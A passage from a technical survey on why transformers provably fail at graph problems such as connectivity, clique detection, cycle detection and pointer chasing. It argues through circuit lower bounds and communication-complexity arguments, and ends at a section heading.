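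The two-row graphs are not enough to prove this when k grows slowly. A path of length k encodes the parity of only k bits, and if k = log₂ n, a lookup table with n rows can compute that parity. The bound that follows from parity, which Chen and colleagues give as 2^Ω(k^(1/(d+1))), is then smaller than n, which is too small to be useful.

The proof by Chen and colleagues uses graphs with many alternative routes. An AND gate becomes segments in series, all of which a path must cross, and an OR gate becomes parallel segments, of which a path needs only one. For the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄), two parallel connections lead from s to a middle vertex and two more lead from there to t. They nest these constructions d times, with u segments in each series, so that a path from s to t has length about k = u^d. They then show that circuits of depth d, about half the depth of the nested formula,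 need very many gates to evaluate it. As in the parity proof, they simplify the circuit one level at a time with random choices, but they design these choices to preserve the formula's structure.

A constant-precision transformer corresponds to circuits of some fixed depth h with at most n^a gates, where a is also fixed. By the lower bound, such circuits can find all paths of length up to k in large graphs only if k^(1/h)/h is at most a constant multiple of a. This limit on k does not depend on the size of the graph, so each model has some finite distance beyond which it makes mistakes on sufficiently large graphs. The same reasoning applies to transformers with hard attention, although the exponent a can be enormous.

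Chen and colleagues' bound also has little room for improvement. Proving a bound of n^(k^Ω(1/d)) for all k and d would show that undirected connectivity is outside NC1, which would separate NC1 from L, and no one has managed to do that. For constant depth, this stronger bound hardly differs from theirs, so the obstacle concerns circuits whose depth grows with n.

When path length is limited, deciding whether s can reach t is equally hard in directed and undirected graphs. A directed graph can be converted to an undirected one that has k + 1 copies of its vertices, numbered 0 to k. For each arrow from u to v, an edge joins u in each copy to v in the next, and each vertex is also joined to itself in the next copy. An undirected path of length k from s in copy 0 to t in copy k must advance one copy at every step, so it follows every arrow in the right direction.

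In the earlier example with arrows s → a, b → a and b → t, let k = 3. The converted graph contains a path from s in copy 0 to t in copy 3, but it goes back from copy 1 to copy 0 and so has length five, which exceeds the limit of three. This is also why finding the length of a shortest path is NL-complete even in undirected graphs, as Alvarez and Greenlaw record in *A Compendium of Problems Complete for Symmetric Logarithmic Space*. Deciding whether an undirected graph has any path between two vertices, however, is in L.

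### Cycles, two-colourings and components

Several other questions about undirected graphs are as hard as connectivity, because a small change to the graph turns one question into the other. Alvarez and Greenlaw list many of them as complete for symmetric logarithmic space, the class of problems that reduce to undirected st-connectivity in logarithmic space. Reingold's theorem implies that this class equals L.

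The results apply to transformers only if the reductions are simple. A reduction that can use logarithmic memory can solve any problem in L by itself, so almost every problem in L is complete for L under such reductions. The reductions below only copy the graph and add or subdivide edges, which a constant-depth circuit can do.

**Cycle detection.** Cook and McKenzie start with a graph that has no cycles and choose two of its vertices, s and t, that are not joined by an edge. Adding an edge between s and t creates a cycle exactly when the graph already has a path between them. The two-row and five-row graphs have no cycles before their ends are joined, so deciding whether a graph contains a cycle is outside AC0, and outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1.

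**Bipartiteness.** A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be coloured with two colours so that the ends of every edge differ, which is possible exactly when the graph has no cycle of odd length. Alvarez and Greenlaw give a reduction that uses two copies of the graph, but a simpler version needs only one. It puts a new vertex in the middle of every edge, so that every path between two original vertices has even length, and then joins s directly to t. If the original graph had a path from s to t, that path now forms an odd cycle with the new edge. Otherwise the new edge lies on no cycle and the graph is bipartite. For the bits 1, 0, 1, the path from s to t grows from three edges to six, and the new edge completes a cycle of seven.

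**Counting components.** Even deciding whether a graph has an odd or even number of components is as hard as st-connectivity. Take two copies of a graph with c components, and add an edge between s and t in one copy. If s and t were already connected, the total is still 2c, which is even. If not, the edge merges two components and the total is 2c − 1, which is odd. For example, the graph built from the bits 1, 0, 1 gives a total of four components, and the one built from 1, 1, 1 gives three.

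Counting components is easier if the graph is known to have no cycles. Each edge of such a graph reduces the number of components by one, so a graph with n vertices and m edges has n − m components. The two-row graph for 1, 0, 1 has eight vertices and six edges, so it has two components. A TC0 circuit can compute n − m, so it can decide whether a graph without cycles is connected. But deciding whether two particular vertices of such a graph are connected is still complete for L, as Cook and McKenzie's construction shows.

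## What do circuit lower bounds say about detecting cliques?

Unlike connectivity, k-clique is in AC0 for any fixed k, because a depth-two circuit can check every set of k vertices using about n^k gates, which is polynomial in n. The lower bounds for k-clique therefore concern the exponent, and theorists want to know whether constant-depth circuits can solve the problem with far fewer gates.

The exponent matters for transformers because the circuit that simulates a given model has a size, such as N⁴, that does not depend on the clique size k. If detecting a k-clique takes more gates than that, the model must make mistakes.

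### Lower bounds on the exponent

Lynch proved the first lower bound on the size of constant-depth circuits that detect k-cliques in 1986, and Beame improved it in 1990. In both bounds, the exponent on the number of vertices shrinks as the circuit gets deeper. Rossman removed this dependence on depth in *On the Constant-Depth Complexity of k-Clique* (2008).

| Result | Exponent of n at depth h | For k = 100 and h = 10 |
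|---|---|---|
| Lynch, lower bound | a constant times √k / h^1.5 | 0.32 times the constant |
| Beame, lower bound | k/(89h²) | 0.01 |
| Rossman, lower bound | k/4 | 25 |
| Exhaustive search, upper bound | k | 100 |

Beame's bound exceeds n², roughly the number of input bits, only if k is more than 178h². At depth 10, the clique must therefore have more than 17,800 vertices. As Rossman points out, the older bounds did not rule out depth-10 circuits with O(n²) gates for 100-clique. The new bound shows that 100-clique needs more than n^25 gates at every constant depth, once n is large enough.

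### The planting argument

The proof adds a clique at a random place in a random graph and shows that this almost never changes the output of a small circuit. If each pair of vertices has an edge with probability p, the expected number of k-cliques falls below one when p drops below about n^(−2/(k−1)). Slightly below this threshold, the random graph almost certainly has no k-clique. Chukhin gives a version of the argument that follows polynomials through the circuit.

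1. Draw a random graph slightly below the threshold, and then draw a random set A of k vertices. Adding all the missing edges inside A creates a k-clique, which is almost certainly the only one.
2. Treat each missing edge inside A as a variable, and fix the rest of the graph. A correct circuit now outputs 1 only if all these variables are 1, so it computes their product.
3. An AND gate multiplies its inputs, and an OR gate turns x and y into x + y − xy, so every gate computes a polynomial in the variables. Each input involves one edge and therefore at most two vertices of A, while the product at the output involves all k.
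4. Choose a number s between 2 and k. Somewhere in the circuit, a gate must multiply two terms that each involve at most s vertices of A and obtain a term that involves more than s.
5. The circuit's designer chose the gates before anyone drew A. Any particular gate therefore performs this step with a probability of only about n^(−s) · p^(−s(s−1)/2).
6. Almost every draw requires some gate to perform the step, so the circuit needs at least about n^s · p^(s(s−1)/2) gates.

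In step 5, n^(−s) is the probability that s randomly placed vertices land exactly where the gate needs them. The other factor makes the step more likely, because the random graph already contains many edges. The bound is strongest when s is about k/2. For k = 100, p is about n^(−2/99) and 50 vertices form 1,225 pairs, so the bound is n^50 · n^(−24.7), or about n^25.

Exhaustive search combines all the variables for a set A in one step, using a single AND gate, but the circuit needs a separate gate for every possible A.

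The formula in step 6 also gives the number of s-vertex cliques in the random graph, up to a constant factor. A search that builds cliques one vertex at a time would therefore encounter about n^(k/4) partial cliques at the stage where they are most numerous. This suggests that n^(k/4) is the right circuit size for random graphs, and it very nearly is. In a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study, *The Constant-Depth Complexity of k-Clique* (2009), Rossman described constant-depth circuits by Kazuyuki Amano that have n^(k/4 + constant) gates and almost always distinguish a random graph at the threshold from the same graph with a planted clique.

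Planting cliques in such graphs therefore cannot raise the exponent much above k/4. Other graphs may be harder, and Rossman left open whether the exponent for all graphs is as high as k. The difference is large for circuits without NOT gates. According to Rossman's *The Monotone Complexity of k-Clique on Random Graphs*, they need about n^k gates to be right on every graph, as Razborov proved in 1985, but only n^(k/4 + constant) to be right on most random graphs.

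*Circuit complexity of CLIQUE with a logarithmic negation budget* (2026) proves that a polynomial-size circuit of any depth needs many NOT gates to detect cliques whose size grows with the graph. The proof shows that circuits without NOT gates cannot easily distinguish k-cliques from Turán graphs, whose vertices are split into k − 1 groups with every edge between groups and none within them. This result does not limit transformers, because a feed-forward step can easily compute NOT at every position.

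### Cliques that grow with the graph

Rossman's proof covers cliques of constant size, for which the random graph is sparse. With a million vertices, the threshold edge probability is 0.001 for cliques of size k = 5 but 0.97 for k = 1,000. The proof does not work for graphs that dense.

For k above log n, earlier results gave lower bounds of only 2^Ω(log² n) or 2^Ω(k^(1/(h−1))) gates. These bounds grow faster than any polynomial, so they already placed the problem outside AC0, but they are far smaller than the number of sets an exhaustive search checks. With a million vertices and k = 1,000, that number is about 10^3432, while 2^(log² n) is about 10^120.

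Chukhin proved in November 2026 that depth-h circuits need n^Ω(k) gates to detect k-cliques for all k from 3 up to n^(1/(h−1)−ε), for any constant ε > 0. If k grows more slowly than every power of n, the exponent is again about k/4. By Chukhin's account, the theorem came out of a conversation with an OpenAI model and "seemed too good to be true". OpenAI's Codex then developed and checked the first full proof.

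The new proof replaces the switching lemma in step 5 with a theorem by Avishay Tal about Fourier expansions, which write a Boolean function as a weighted sum of products of rescaled inputs. In the expansion of a small constant-depth circuit, products of more than D edges, for some number D, have almost none of the total squared weight. A product of at most D edges touches at most 2D vertices, so it is unlikely to cover the randomly placed vertices if D is much smaller than n. For the gates that matter, D is about k^(h−1), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is why k has to stay below n^(1/(h−1)).

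The range of k also cannot extend to n, because exhaustive search needs only n^(o(k)) gates when k is close to n. The exponent is then a vanishing fraction of k.

The theorem's limit on k becomes very restrictive at the depths of the circuits that simulate transformers. At depth 3, k can be almost as large as √n. But the circuit for a 12-layer hard-attention transformer has depth 135, and at that depth the theorem covers k = 33 only for graphs with more than 10^203 vertices. For such a model, the theorem describes only how the difficulty grows as the number of vertices tends to infinity.

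### From circuits to transformers

*Looped Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies Rossman's bound directly to a transformer. The paper studies models that generate text by filling in masked positions, and uses k-clique to show that masked positions can serve as working memory. Its negative result is for a model with constant precision, logarithmic width, a fixed number of layers and no extra masked positions. The paper assumes that AC0 circuits with O(N^C) gates, for some constant C, can simulate this model.

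The input has one token for each ordered pair of vertices, so N is about n² and the circuit has O(n^(2C)) gates. If the model decided k-clique, so would this circuit. But k-clique needs more than n^(k/4) gates. For any fixed k > 8C, k/4 exceeds 2C, so the circuit is too small for large n and the model cannot decide k-clique.

With C = 3, the simulating circuit has about n⁶ gates. Detecting 25-cliques takes more than n^6.25 gates, so the model must be wrong on some large graphs. This argument fixes the model first and then chooses k. It is consistent with every fixed k having its own AC0 circuit, because the circuit for 25-clique may be larger than any circuit that simulates this model.

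Lee and colleagues do not specify C, but the circuit sizes estimated earlier give values for it. Each row below assumes a fixed number of layers and no padding.

| Model | Gates in the simulating circuit | Smallest k ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Constant precision, width proportional to log N, adjacency bits | about n⁸ | 33 |
| Constant precision, width proportional to n, adjacency rows | about n⁵ | 21 |
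| Hard attention, one layer with one head, unlimited vectors | about n⁸ | 33 |
| Hard attention, 12 layers with 12 heads each, unlimited vectors | n to the power of about 47 trillion | about 186 trillion |

At constant precision, adding layers or heads does not raise the exponent, so no such model with logarithmic width and any fixed number of layers can decide 33-clique on all graphs. This result does not rely on a conjecture, but it assumes that the model rounds after every addition. For hard attention with unlimited vectors, the exponent grows so quickly with the number of layers that the result soon becomes useless.

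These models also fail on ordinary random graphs. Rossman's main theorem is that a constant-depth circuit with O(n^t) gates almost always gives the same output on a random graph before and after a clique of any fixed size is planted in it, if the edge probability is n^(−1/(2t−1)). For C = 3, t is 6 and the edge probability is n^(−1/11), which is 0.28 for a million vertices. Such a graph almost certainly has no 25-clique. If a test set consists of these graphs and half of them have a planted 25-clique, the model's accuracy approaches 50 per cent as n grows.

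Rossman's theorem applies only above some unspecified number of vertices, whatever the clique size. The constant factor in the circuit size also matters, because the lower bound of n^6.25 is larger than n⁶ by a factor of only n^0.25. If the simulating circuit had 1,000n⁶ gates, the two bounds would not conflict until the graph had 10^12 vertices. The constant matters much less for larger cliques. For 100-clique, the lower bound is n^25, which exceeds 1,000n⁶ even for very small n.

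The argument does not settle whether the model can detect triangles or 4-cliques, because the lower bounds are only n^0.75 and n gates, while the circuit in the example has n⁶. Even a tight lower bound could not rule out detecting k-cliques for any k up to 6, because exhaustive search needs at most n⁶ gates. For k from 7 to 24, whether the model can detect k-cliques depends on the true exponent of the required circuit size. If that exponent is k, the model cannot detect any of these cliques either.

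A transformer may be unable to find triangles even when a small enough circuit for the task exists, because it must also move the necessary information between positions. Communication arguments based on this requirement show that some narrow models cannot find triangles.

Lee and colleagues remove the obstacle by giving the model n^k extra masked positions, one for each ordered list of k vertices. These work like the positions for triples in the earlier triangle count, but with k(k−1)/2 heads instead of three. The answer position then only checks whether any list is a clique. For 25-clique on 100 vertices, this construction uses 300 heads and 10^50 positions.

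Rossman's bound also shows that the number of positions must grow with k. A constant-precision model of logarithmic width with P positions can be simulated by a circuit of about P⁴ gates, so it needs at least about n^(k/16) positions to decide k-clique. For 100-clique, it needs at least about n^6.25 positions.

### Why the argument stops at log precision

At log precision, the simulating circuit needs majority gates, and step 5 of the planting argument no longer works. Chukhin's version relies on the circuit having almost no Fourier weight on products of many edges. But a threshold circuit can compute parity, which has all its Fourier weight on the product of all the inputs.

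*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reports that no one has proved an explicit lower bound against TC0 circuits of more than a small constant depth. Strong bounds are missing even at depth three. Showing that a particular model can't decide k-clique would take less than proving that a problem lies outside TC0, because the proof would only have to rule out circuits of one polynomial size. Yet Chukhin notes that, for circuits of arbitrary depth, no one has proved that any problem in NP needs more than a linear number of gates. NP contains the problems whose yes-answers a polynomial-time algorithm can verify when given a suitable hint, such as the vertices of a clique. So no known theorem rules out a log-precision transformer that decides 100-clique.

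Counting does not obviously make the task easy. In the random graph with a million vertices and edge probability 0.28, the number of edges typically varies by about 319,000 from one draw to the next. Planting a 25-clique adds at most 300 edges, so the total is almost useless for detecting it.

Arithmetic also helps by combining smaller cliques. To find a 6-clique, one can build a new graph with a vertex for every edge of the original, and join two vertices if the four endpoints of their edges form a 4-clique. A triangle in the new graph then corresponds to a 6-clique in the original. Matrix multiplication can find a triangle among m vertices in about m^ω steps, where ω is the smallest exponent for multiplying m × m matrices. Nešetřil and Poljak used this idea in 1985 to detect k-cliques in about n^(ωk/3) steps.

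Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts that OpenAI proved in October 2026 that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is at most 9/4, and in November that this is optimal. Detecting a k-clique by matrix multiplication therefore takes about n^(3k/4) steps, or n^4.5 instead of n⁶ for a 6-clique. Circuits of unlimited depth can use the same method, so they do not need the n^k gates of exhaustive search. The proof that ω cannot be smaller applies to arithmetic circuits and does not rule out faster clique algorithms of another kind.

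Parameterized complexity, which studies how running time depends on a quantity such as k, gives a general reason to doubt that log-precision models can detect large cliques. Its standard assumption implies that no algorithm solves k-clique in f(k) · n^c steps with the same exponent c for every k. A procedure that produced a log-precision transformer for each k, all with simulating circuits of size O(N^C) for the same C, would give such an algorithm. The Exponential Time Hypothesis once supported this assumption but has now been refuted, although the algorithms that refuted it are not known to speed up k-clique.

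### When k is part of the input

Deciding whether a graph has a clique of k vertices is NP-complete when k is part of the input, as Richard Karp proved in 1972. Satisfiability of logical formulas, another NP-complete problem, reduces to it as follows. The formula has m clauses, all of which must hold, and each is an OR of three literals (variables or negated variables). The graph has one vertex for each literal in each clause, 3m in total. An edge joins two vertices if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as x and NOT x would. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when the graph has a clique of m vertices, one from each clause.

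For the shorter formula (x OR y) AND (NOT x OR y), the graph has four vertices and k = 2. The x in the first clause has an edge to the y in the second, but no edge to NOT x. That edge is a 2-clique and corresponds to setting both x and y to true.

Constant-depth circuits can reduce any NP problem to clique. If a log-precision transformer could decide clique for every k, TC0 would contain all of NP, and P would equal NP. Showing that no such transformer exists therefore requires only the assumption that TC0 ≠ NP. This assumption is weaker than those used for connectivity, because L and NL are both contained in NP. For models confined to AC0, the same result holds without any assumption, because the clique size can grow with n.

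The NP-completeness of the clique problem does not show that finding cliques of fixed size is hard, because exhaustive search finds those in polynomial time. In the reduction from satisfiability, the clique contains a third of all the vertices. For cliques of log n vertices in an n-vertex graph, exhaustive search takes about n^(log n) steps, far fewer than the number of possible assignments to a long formula. If finding cliques of this size were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have an algorithm with a similar running time.

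A proof that circuits of any depth need n^Ω(k) gates to detect k-cliques, for some k that grows with n, would settle the question without relying on a conjecture. Chukhin points out that it would also show that some problems in NP have no polynomial-size circuits, and hence that P ≠ NP.

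## Which graph problems are ruled out by how little an attention head can carry?

Without conjectures, circuit theorems prove little about transformers that can count. Another kind of argument needs neither circuits nor conjectures. An attention head returns only one short vector to each position, so the model fails if the answer depends on more information from the rest of the input than this vector can hold. This argument uses only the number of bits a head can carry, so it applies even if the feed-forward steps can compute any function. Below, H is the number of heads in a layer, m is the number of coordinates in the vector each head returns, and p is the number of bits per coordinate.

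### One layer as a message from Alice to Bob

A 2-cycle in a directed graph is a pair of vertices u and v with an arrow from u to v and another from v to u. Suppose the input has one adjacency bit for each ordered pair of the n vertices, followed by an end marker where the model gives its answer. Alice holds the bits for the pairs (u, v) with u < v, and Bob holds the bits for the reversed pairs, in the same order. Each has s = n(n−1)/2 bits, and the graph has a 2-cycle exactly when both strings have a 1 in the same place. Deciding this is the set disjointness problem, which asks whether two sets, each described by a bit string, overlap.

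If the transformer has only one layer, Alice and Bob can compute its answer with a single message.

1. The end marker never changes, so both of them know which vector it uses to score the other positions. Each can compute the scores of their own positions.
2. For each head, Alice adds up the exponentials of her scores, and also the exponentials multiplied by the values. This gives one number and one vector with m coordinates.
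3. She sends these sums to Bob, which takes H(m+1) numbers of about p bits each.
4. Bob adds his own sums, divides to get each head's output, and applies the feed-forward step.

In the earlier example with scores 2, 2, 0, 1 and values 1, 0, 1, 1, suppose Alice holds the first two positions and Bob holds the last two. Alice sends 7.39 for the weighted values and 14.78 for the exponentials. Bob's own sums are both 3.72, so he adds them to Alice's and gets 11.11/18.50 = 0.60, the correct softmax output.

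Alice must send a different message for each possible string. If two strings led to the same message, Bob would give the same answer for both. But the strings differ in at least one place, and if Bob's only 1 is there, the correct answers differ too. Alice therefore needs 2^s different messages, which take s bits. So H(m+1)p must be at least about s, and a one-layer transformer needs Hmp = Ω(n²) to detect 2-cycles.

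A graph with 1,000 vertices gives s = 499,500. A head with 64 coordinates of 16 bits passes on 65 × 16 = 1,040 bits, so the layer would need about 480 such heads. Two layers are enough with one head each and a width proportional to log n. In the first layer, the position for (u,v) fetches the bit for (v,u), and the feed-forward step computes the AND of the two bits. In the second, the end marker checks whether the AND is 1 at any position, which would mean the graph has a 2-cycle.

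Andrew Yao proved in 1979 that set disjointness takes s bits even if Alice and Bob send messages back and forth. Proofs about several layers need this stronger version.

### Matching pairs and triples

In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) used set disjointness to compare two matching problems on a list of N whole numbers. In pair matching, the output at each position must show whether the number there and some number in the list add up to a multiple of M. In triple matching, it must show whether the number there and two others do.

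One head with m = 3 can solve pair matching. It makes the score of positions i and j proportional to cos(2π(xᵢ + xⱼ)/M), which is largest exactly when the sum is a multiple of M. For M = 10, the cosine is 1 for the numbers 3 and 7, but only 0.81 for 3 and 6. If the scores are scaled up enough, softmax puts nearly all the weight on matching positions, which have value 1, and on a blank token, which has value 0 and always scores as high as a match. The head then returns at least about one half if a match exists and almost zero if not.

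Pair matching is easy because the output at each position only has to show whether that position's own element has a match. If the output at a single position has to show whether the list contains any matching pair, one narrow layer fails, as it does for 2-cycles.

Triple matching is hard for one layer even when each position gives its own answer. Sanford and colleagues set the first number to 0 and encode set disjointness in the rest. For each i from 2 to (N+1)/2, Alice writes i if her bit is 1, and Bob writes M − i if his bit is 1. Each writes 1 if their bit is 0. With M = 10 and the strings 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, the list is 0, 2, 1, 4, 1, 7, 6. The first number belongs to a matching triple, 0 + 4 + 6 = 10, because both strings end in 1. Computing the first position's answer therefore solves set disjointness on (N−1)/2 bits, so by the theorem Hmp must be at least a constant times N/log log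 N.

This theorem does not extend to two layers, which can easily solve these particular inputs. Since the first number is 0, the first layer can test for matching pairs among the other numbers, and the second can check whether there were any. For unrestricted lists, Sanford and colleagues conjecture that transformers with any number of layers have the same difficulty, so their depth, width, number of heads or precision must grow at least as fast as some power of N.

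A heuristic count supports the conjecture. If one head adds information about at most mp inputs to a position, then after L layers of H heads a position has information about at most HmpL inputs. When HmpL is well below √N, probably no position has information about two members of a randomly placed triple. But the count does not cover heads that return an average depending slightly on every input.

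The conjecture is relevant to graphs because a directed triangle in an edge list is also a match of three tokens, (u,v), (v,w) and (w,u).

### Choosing the next edge in a search

Depth-first search explores a graph by moving to an unvisited neighbour whenever there is one and stepping back when there is none. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a narrow one-layer transformer cannot even choose the next vertex when there is only one option. The prompt lists the edges of a directed graph, with separate tokens for the source and target of each edge, and ends with a vertex that has exactly one outgoing edge. The model must output the target of that edge.

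The proof uses the INDEX problem, in which Alice has a string of bits and Bob wants to know the bit at one position. Alice does not know which position, so her message must be as long as her string, for the same reason as in set disjointness.

To turn INDEX into a graph, Ma and Sojoudi arrange Alice's bits in a square grid. Each row gets one vertex and each column gets two, one for the bit value 0 and one for 1. Each bit becomes an edge from its row's vertex to the column vertex for its value. Bob then replaces the source of the edge for the bit he wants with q, so the target of q's only edge shows the bit's value. Alice's bits affect only the target tokens, so she can again summarise her share of the layer in H(m+1) numbers.

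A graph with n vertices can encode about n²/9 bits, or 110,889 for 1,000 vertices, so one layer needs Hmp = Ω(n²). The same bound applies to a model that carries out the full search, because the search must begin by following q's only edge. The theorem covers any function that turns scores into attention weights, and Ma and Sojoudi give a machine-checked proof.

The result depends on each edge's source and target being separate tokens. If each edge were a single token, one head could find the edge with source q and copy its target. Ma and Sojoudi show that two layers with Hmp = O(n log n) can carry out the whole search even with separate tokens, since the first layer can copy each source to the target token beside it. They stress that Hmp measures how much information one layer can deliver to one position, and they do not claim that the one-layer model needs more parameters or more time.

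### Unlimited precision

Counting bits gives no lower bound if numbers have unlimited precision, because a single coordinate can then hold the whole input, as in the earlier construction with primes. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, proves lower bounds for one-layer transformers in this case by limiting the size of the final feed-forward network, so that it cannot simply unpack the input.

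One of the problems is function composition. The input lists the values of a function φ from {1, ..., N} to itself, and the model has to decide whether φ(φ(1)) = 1. In a graph with an arrow from each i to φ(i), this holds exactly when two steps from vertex 1 lead back to vertex 1. Kozachinskiy proves that one softmax layer cannot solve the problem if its width and the number of hidden units in its feed-forward step both grow more slowly than every positive power of N (written N^o(1)).

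The proof uses only functions φ for which φ(1) is between 2 and N and every other value is 1 or 2. Alice holds φ(1) and Bob holds the other values. The answer is yes exactly when φ(φ(1)), which Bob holds, is 1.

As before, Bob's share of the layer reduces to m + 1 numbers, which now have unlimited precision. These numbers are the parameters of a rule that outputs yes or no for each of Alice's N − 1 possible inputs. By choosing his values, Bob can produce every pattern of outputs. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every pattern, so here it is at least N − 1. But Goldberg and Jerrum proved in 1995 that the VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters and the number of arithmetic steps. If both of these are N^o(1), so is the VC dimension, which contradicts the lower bound of N − 1.

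Kozachinskiy proves the same limit for deciding whether a list contains two numbers that add up to zero. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) extends the composition result to two different functions, g and h, where the model must output h(g(x)).

Some bounds that hold at low precision disappear at unlimited precision. Kozachinskiy's example is recognising palindromes, for which Alice and Bob have to decide whether their strings are equal. The corresponding graph problem is to decide whether every arrow in a directed graph has a reverse. If Alice's bits are a₁, a₂, … and Bob's are b₁, b₂, …, one head can compute a number proportional to

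(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂)/10 + (a₃ − b₃)/100 + …

This is zero exactly when the strings are equal, so one coordinate is enough if its precision is unlimited. With only N^o(1) bits, the width must grow as a power of N. Deciding whether at least one arrow has a reverse remains hard at any precision, because set disjointness on s bits has VC dimension s, while equality has VC dimension 1.

### When each position holds a row of the adjacency matrix

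With several layers, Alice and Bob need the new vectors at all their positions, because later layers use them. For N positions, they have to exchange about 2NHmp bits per layer. If each position starts with a single bit, sending the whole input would take fewer bits, so there is no contradiction. The argument works for several layers only if each position starts with much more information than a layer can pass on. Adjacency rows meet this condition because each contains n bits.

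Yehudai and colleagues apply the argument to 2-cycles by splitting the vertices into two halves. Alice's string determines the arrows from the first half to the second, and Bob's determines the arrows back, so each string has n²/4 bits. Alice knows the rows of the first half and Bob knows those of the second. In L layers, Alice and Bob exchange about 2nHmpL bits. This must be at least n²/4, so HmpL must be at least about n/8. If Hmp is n^0.9, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to n^0.1, so logarithmic depth is not enough to compensate for a narrow model.

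The bound is stronger if the model has no residual connections, which add a position's old vector to its new one. Everything after the first layer then depends only on the vectors that Alice and Bob exchange in that layer, so adding layers does not help, and Hmp itself must be Ω(n).

Yehudai and colleagues note that their theorem depends on how the graph is encoded. In an edge list, each 2-cycle is a matching pair of tokens, so two layers of logarithmic width can detect it. Even with adjacency rows, the difficulty comes from dense graphs. If no vertex has more than Δ edges, their lower bound on HmpL falls from Ω(n) to Ω(Δ). The constants are also small. For 1,000 vertices, n/8 is 125, and a single head with eight 16-bit coordinates exceeds that with 128 bits.

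Sanford and colleagues had already proved bounds of this kind for longer cycles. They considered such a bound uninteresting for ordinary attention on dense graphs, because any model that compresses a row of n bits into a short vector loses information, whatever kind of attention it uses. They therefore strengthened the model by letting the attention score of two vertices depend directly on the edges between them. A single head can then detect a 2-cycle, but longer cycles remain hard.

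| Pattern | Alice's edges | Bob's edges | Fixed edges | Bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed 3-cycle | from group 1 to group 2 | from group 2 to group 3 | each vertex of group 3 to its partner in group 1 | n²/16 |
| Undirected 5-cycle | between groups 1 and 2 | between groups 4 and 5 | partners in groups 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 5 and 1 | n²/25 |

In both constructions, the graph contains the cycle exactly when Alice and Bob have a 1 in the same position. Sanford and colleagues prove that HmpL must be Ω(n/log² n) for any number of layers, even with the extra help. They use 5-cycles instead of 4-cycles because Alice's edges alone could form a 4-cycle.

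The construction does not work for undirected triangles because Alice's edge and Bob's edge in the same triangle would share a vertex, and that vertex's row would contain bits from both of them. In the directed case, a row lists only outgoing edges, so Alice's bits and Bob's bits stay in separate rows.

### Following pointers in a model that reads from left to right

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first unconditional limit for softmax transformers with any fixed number of layers and short tokens. The limit covers decoder-only transformers, the type behind most language models, in which a causal mask hides later positions.

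The task is sequential function composition, which amounts to following labelled arrows in a graph. The prompt contains L tables of arrows, a starting vertex and, in the last token, a list of labels. The model follows the starting vertex's only arrow in the first table, then the arrow with the first label in the second table, and so on, and outputs the vertex it reaches after L steps. The tables appear in reverse order, starting with the one for the last step, which is by far the longest.

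For example, let L = 2. The first table contains the arrows 1 → 2 and 2 → 1. In the second table, vertex 2 has an arrow to 4 with label 1 and an arrow to 2 with label 2. The path from vertex 1 first goes to 2. It then goes to 4 if the label in the last token is 1, or stays at 2 if the label is 2.

In *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026) describe the task as an iterated INDEX problem, since the answer to each lookup determines the next one. A closely related problem in communication complexity is pointer chasing, in which two players each hold a function and take turns applying them. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) explains that k rounds of messages are trivially enough for k steps, and that most research studies the case of k − 1 rounds.

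Chen and colleagues prove that an L-layer decoder-only transformer cannot perform L-step composition on prompts of N tokens if Hmp is at most N^(1/16^L). A transformer with L + 1 layers can do it with one head per layer and a width that is a power of log N. Its last position looks up the starting vertex in the first layer and then follows one arrow in each later layer.

The exponent shrinks rapidly with depth, from 1/256 for two layers to 1/4,096 for three. The theorem therefore rules out a model with Hmp = 1,000 only if the prompt has at least 10^768 tokens for two layers, or 10^12,288 for three. It shows how the required model size grows with prompt length, but does not constrain such models at realistic lengths.

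Circuit bounds could not have given this result, because for fixed L the task is in AC0, like finding paths of any fixed length. The theorem also holds when L grows roughly as fast as log log N. Letting the number of steps grow slowly enough with N therefore gives a single task that no decoder-only transformer with a fixed number of layers, logarithmic width and log precision can solve.

The proof divides the prompt among L + 2 players: one for each table, one for the starting vertex and one for the labels. Each layer is a round of communication. A player can question anyone who holds an earlier part of the prompt, and a player with k tokens receives at most 2Hmpk bits in each reply. After replying, a player forgets the question, because the mask prevents later tokens from changing the vectors at earlier positions. The proof then tracks which inputs remain possible.

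1. After each round, it fixes the replies that the players with later parts of the prompt have received, and keeps only the tables that would have produced those replies. The earlier tables are so much longer than the replies that a large number of versions remain.
2. It also keeps enough versions of the shorter tables that the path could still reach many different entries of the next table.
3. After L rounds, the last player has received the same replies for every remaining version of the longest table, and so gives the same answer for all of them.
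4. For that answer to be correct, all remaining versions would have to agree on every entry that the path could reach. Too many versions remain for this to be possible.

The order of the prompt is essential because the labels come last, where the mask keeps the table entries from attending to them. The entries' vectors would have to carry enough information for every possible list of labels, and they are too small for that. Without the mask, the first layer could send the labels to every position. Later layers could then compute where each entry's arrow leads after two steps, then four, then eight, so O(log L) layers would be enough.

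This is also why the theorem does not directly apply to st-connectivity. If each vertex had a single unlabelled arrow, the table entries could use the doubling method even with a mask, because the tables for later steps come earlier in the prompt.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the bound to models that also contain linear attention, which takes less compute and replaces the exponential with a simple product. L − 1 ordinary attention layers still cannot perform L-step composition, even if 2^(3L²) linear-attention layers follow each of them. All these proofs count bits, so they need limited precision. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) report in *Indexing* that nobody has proved a comparable bound for softmax transformers with several layers and infinite precision, even with a mask.

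### Why unmasked transformers are harder to rule out

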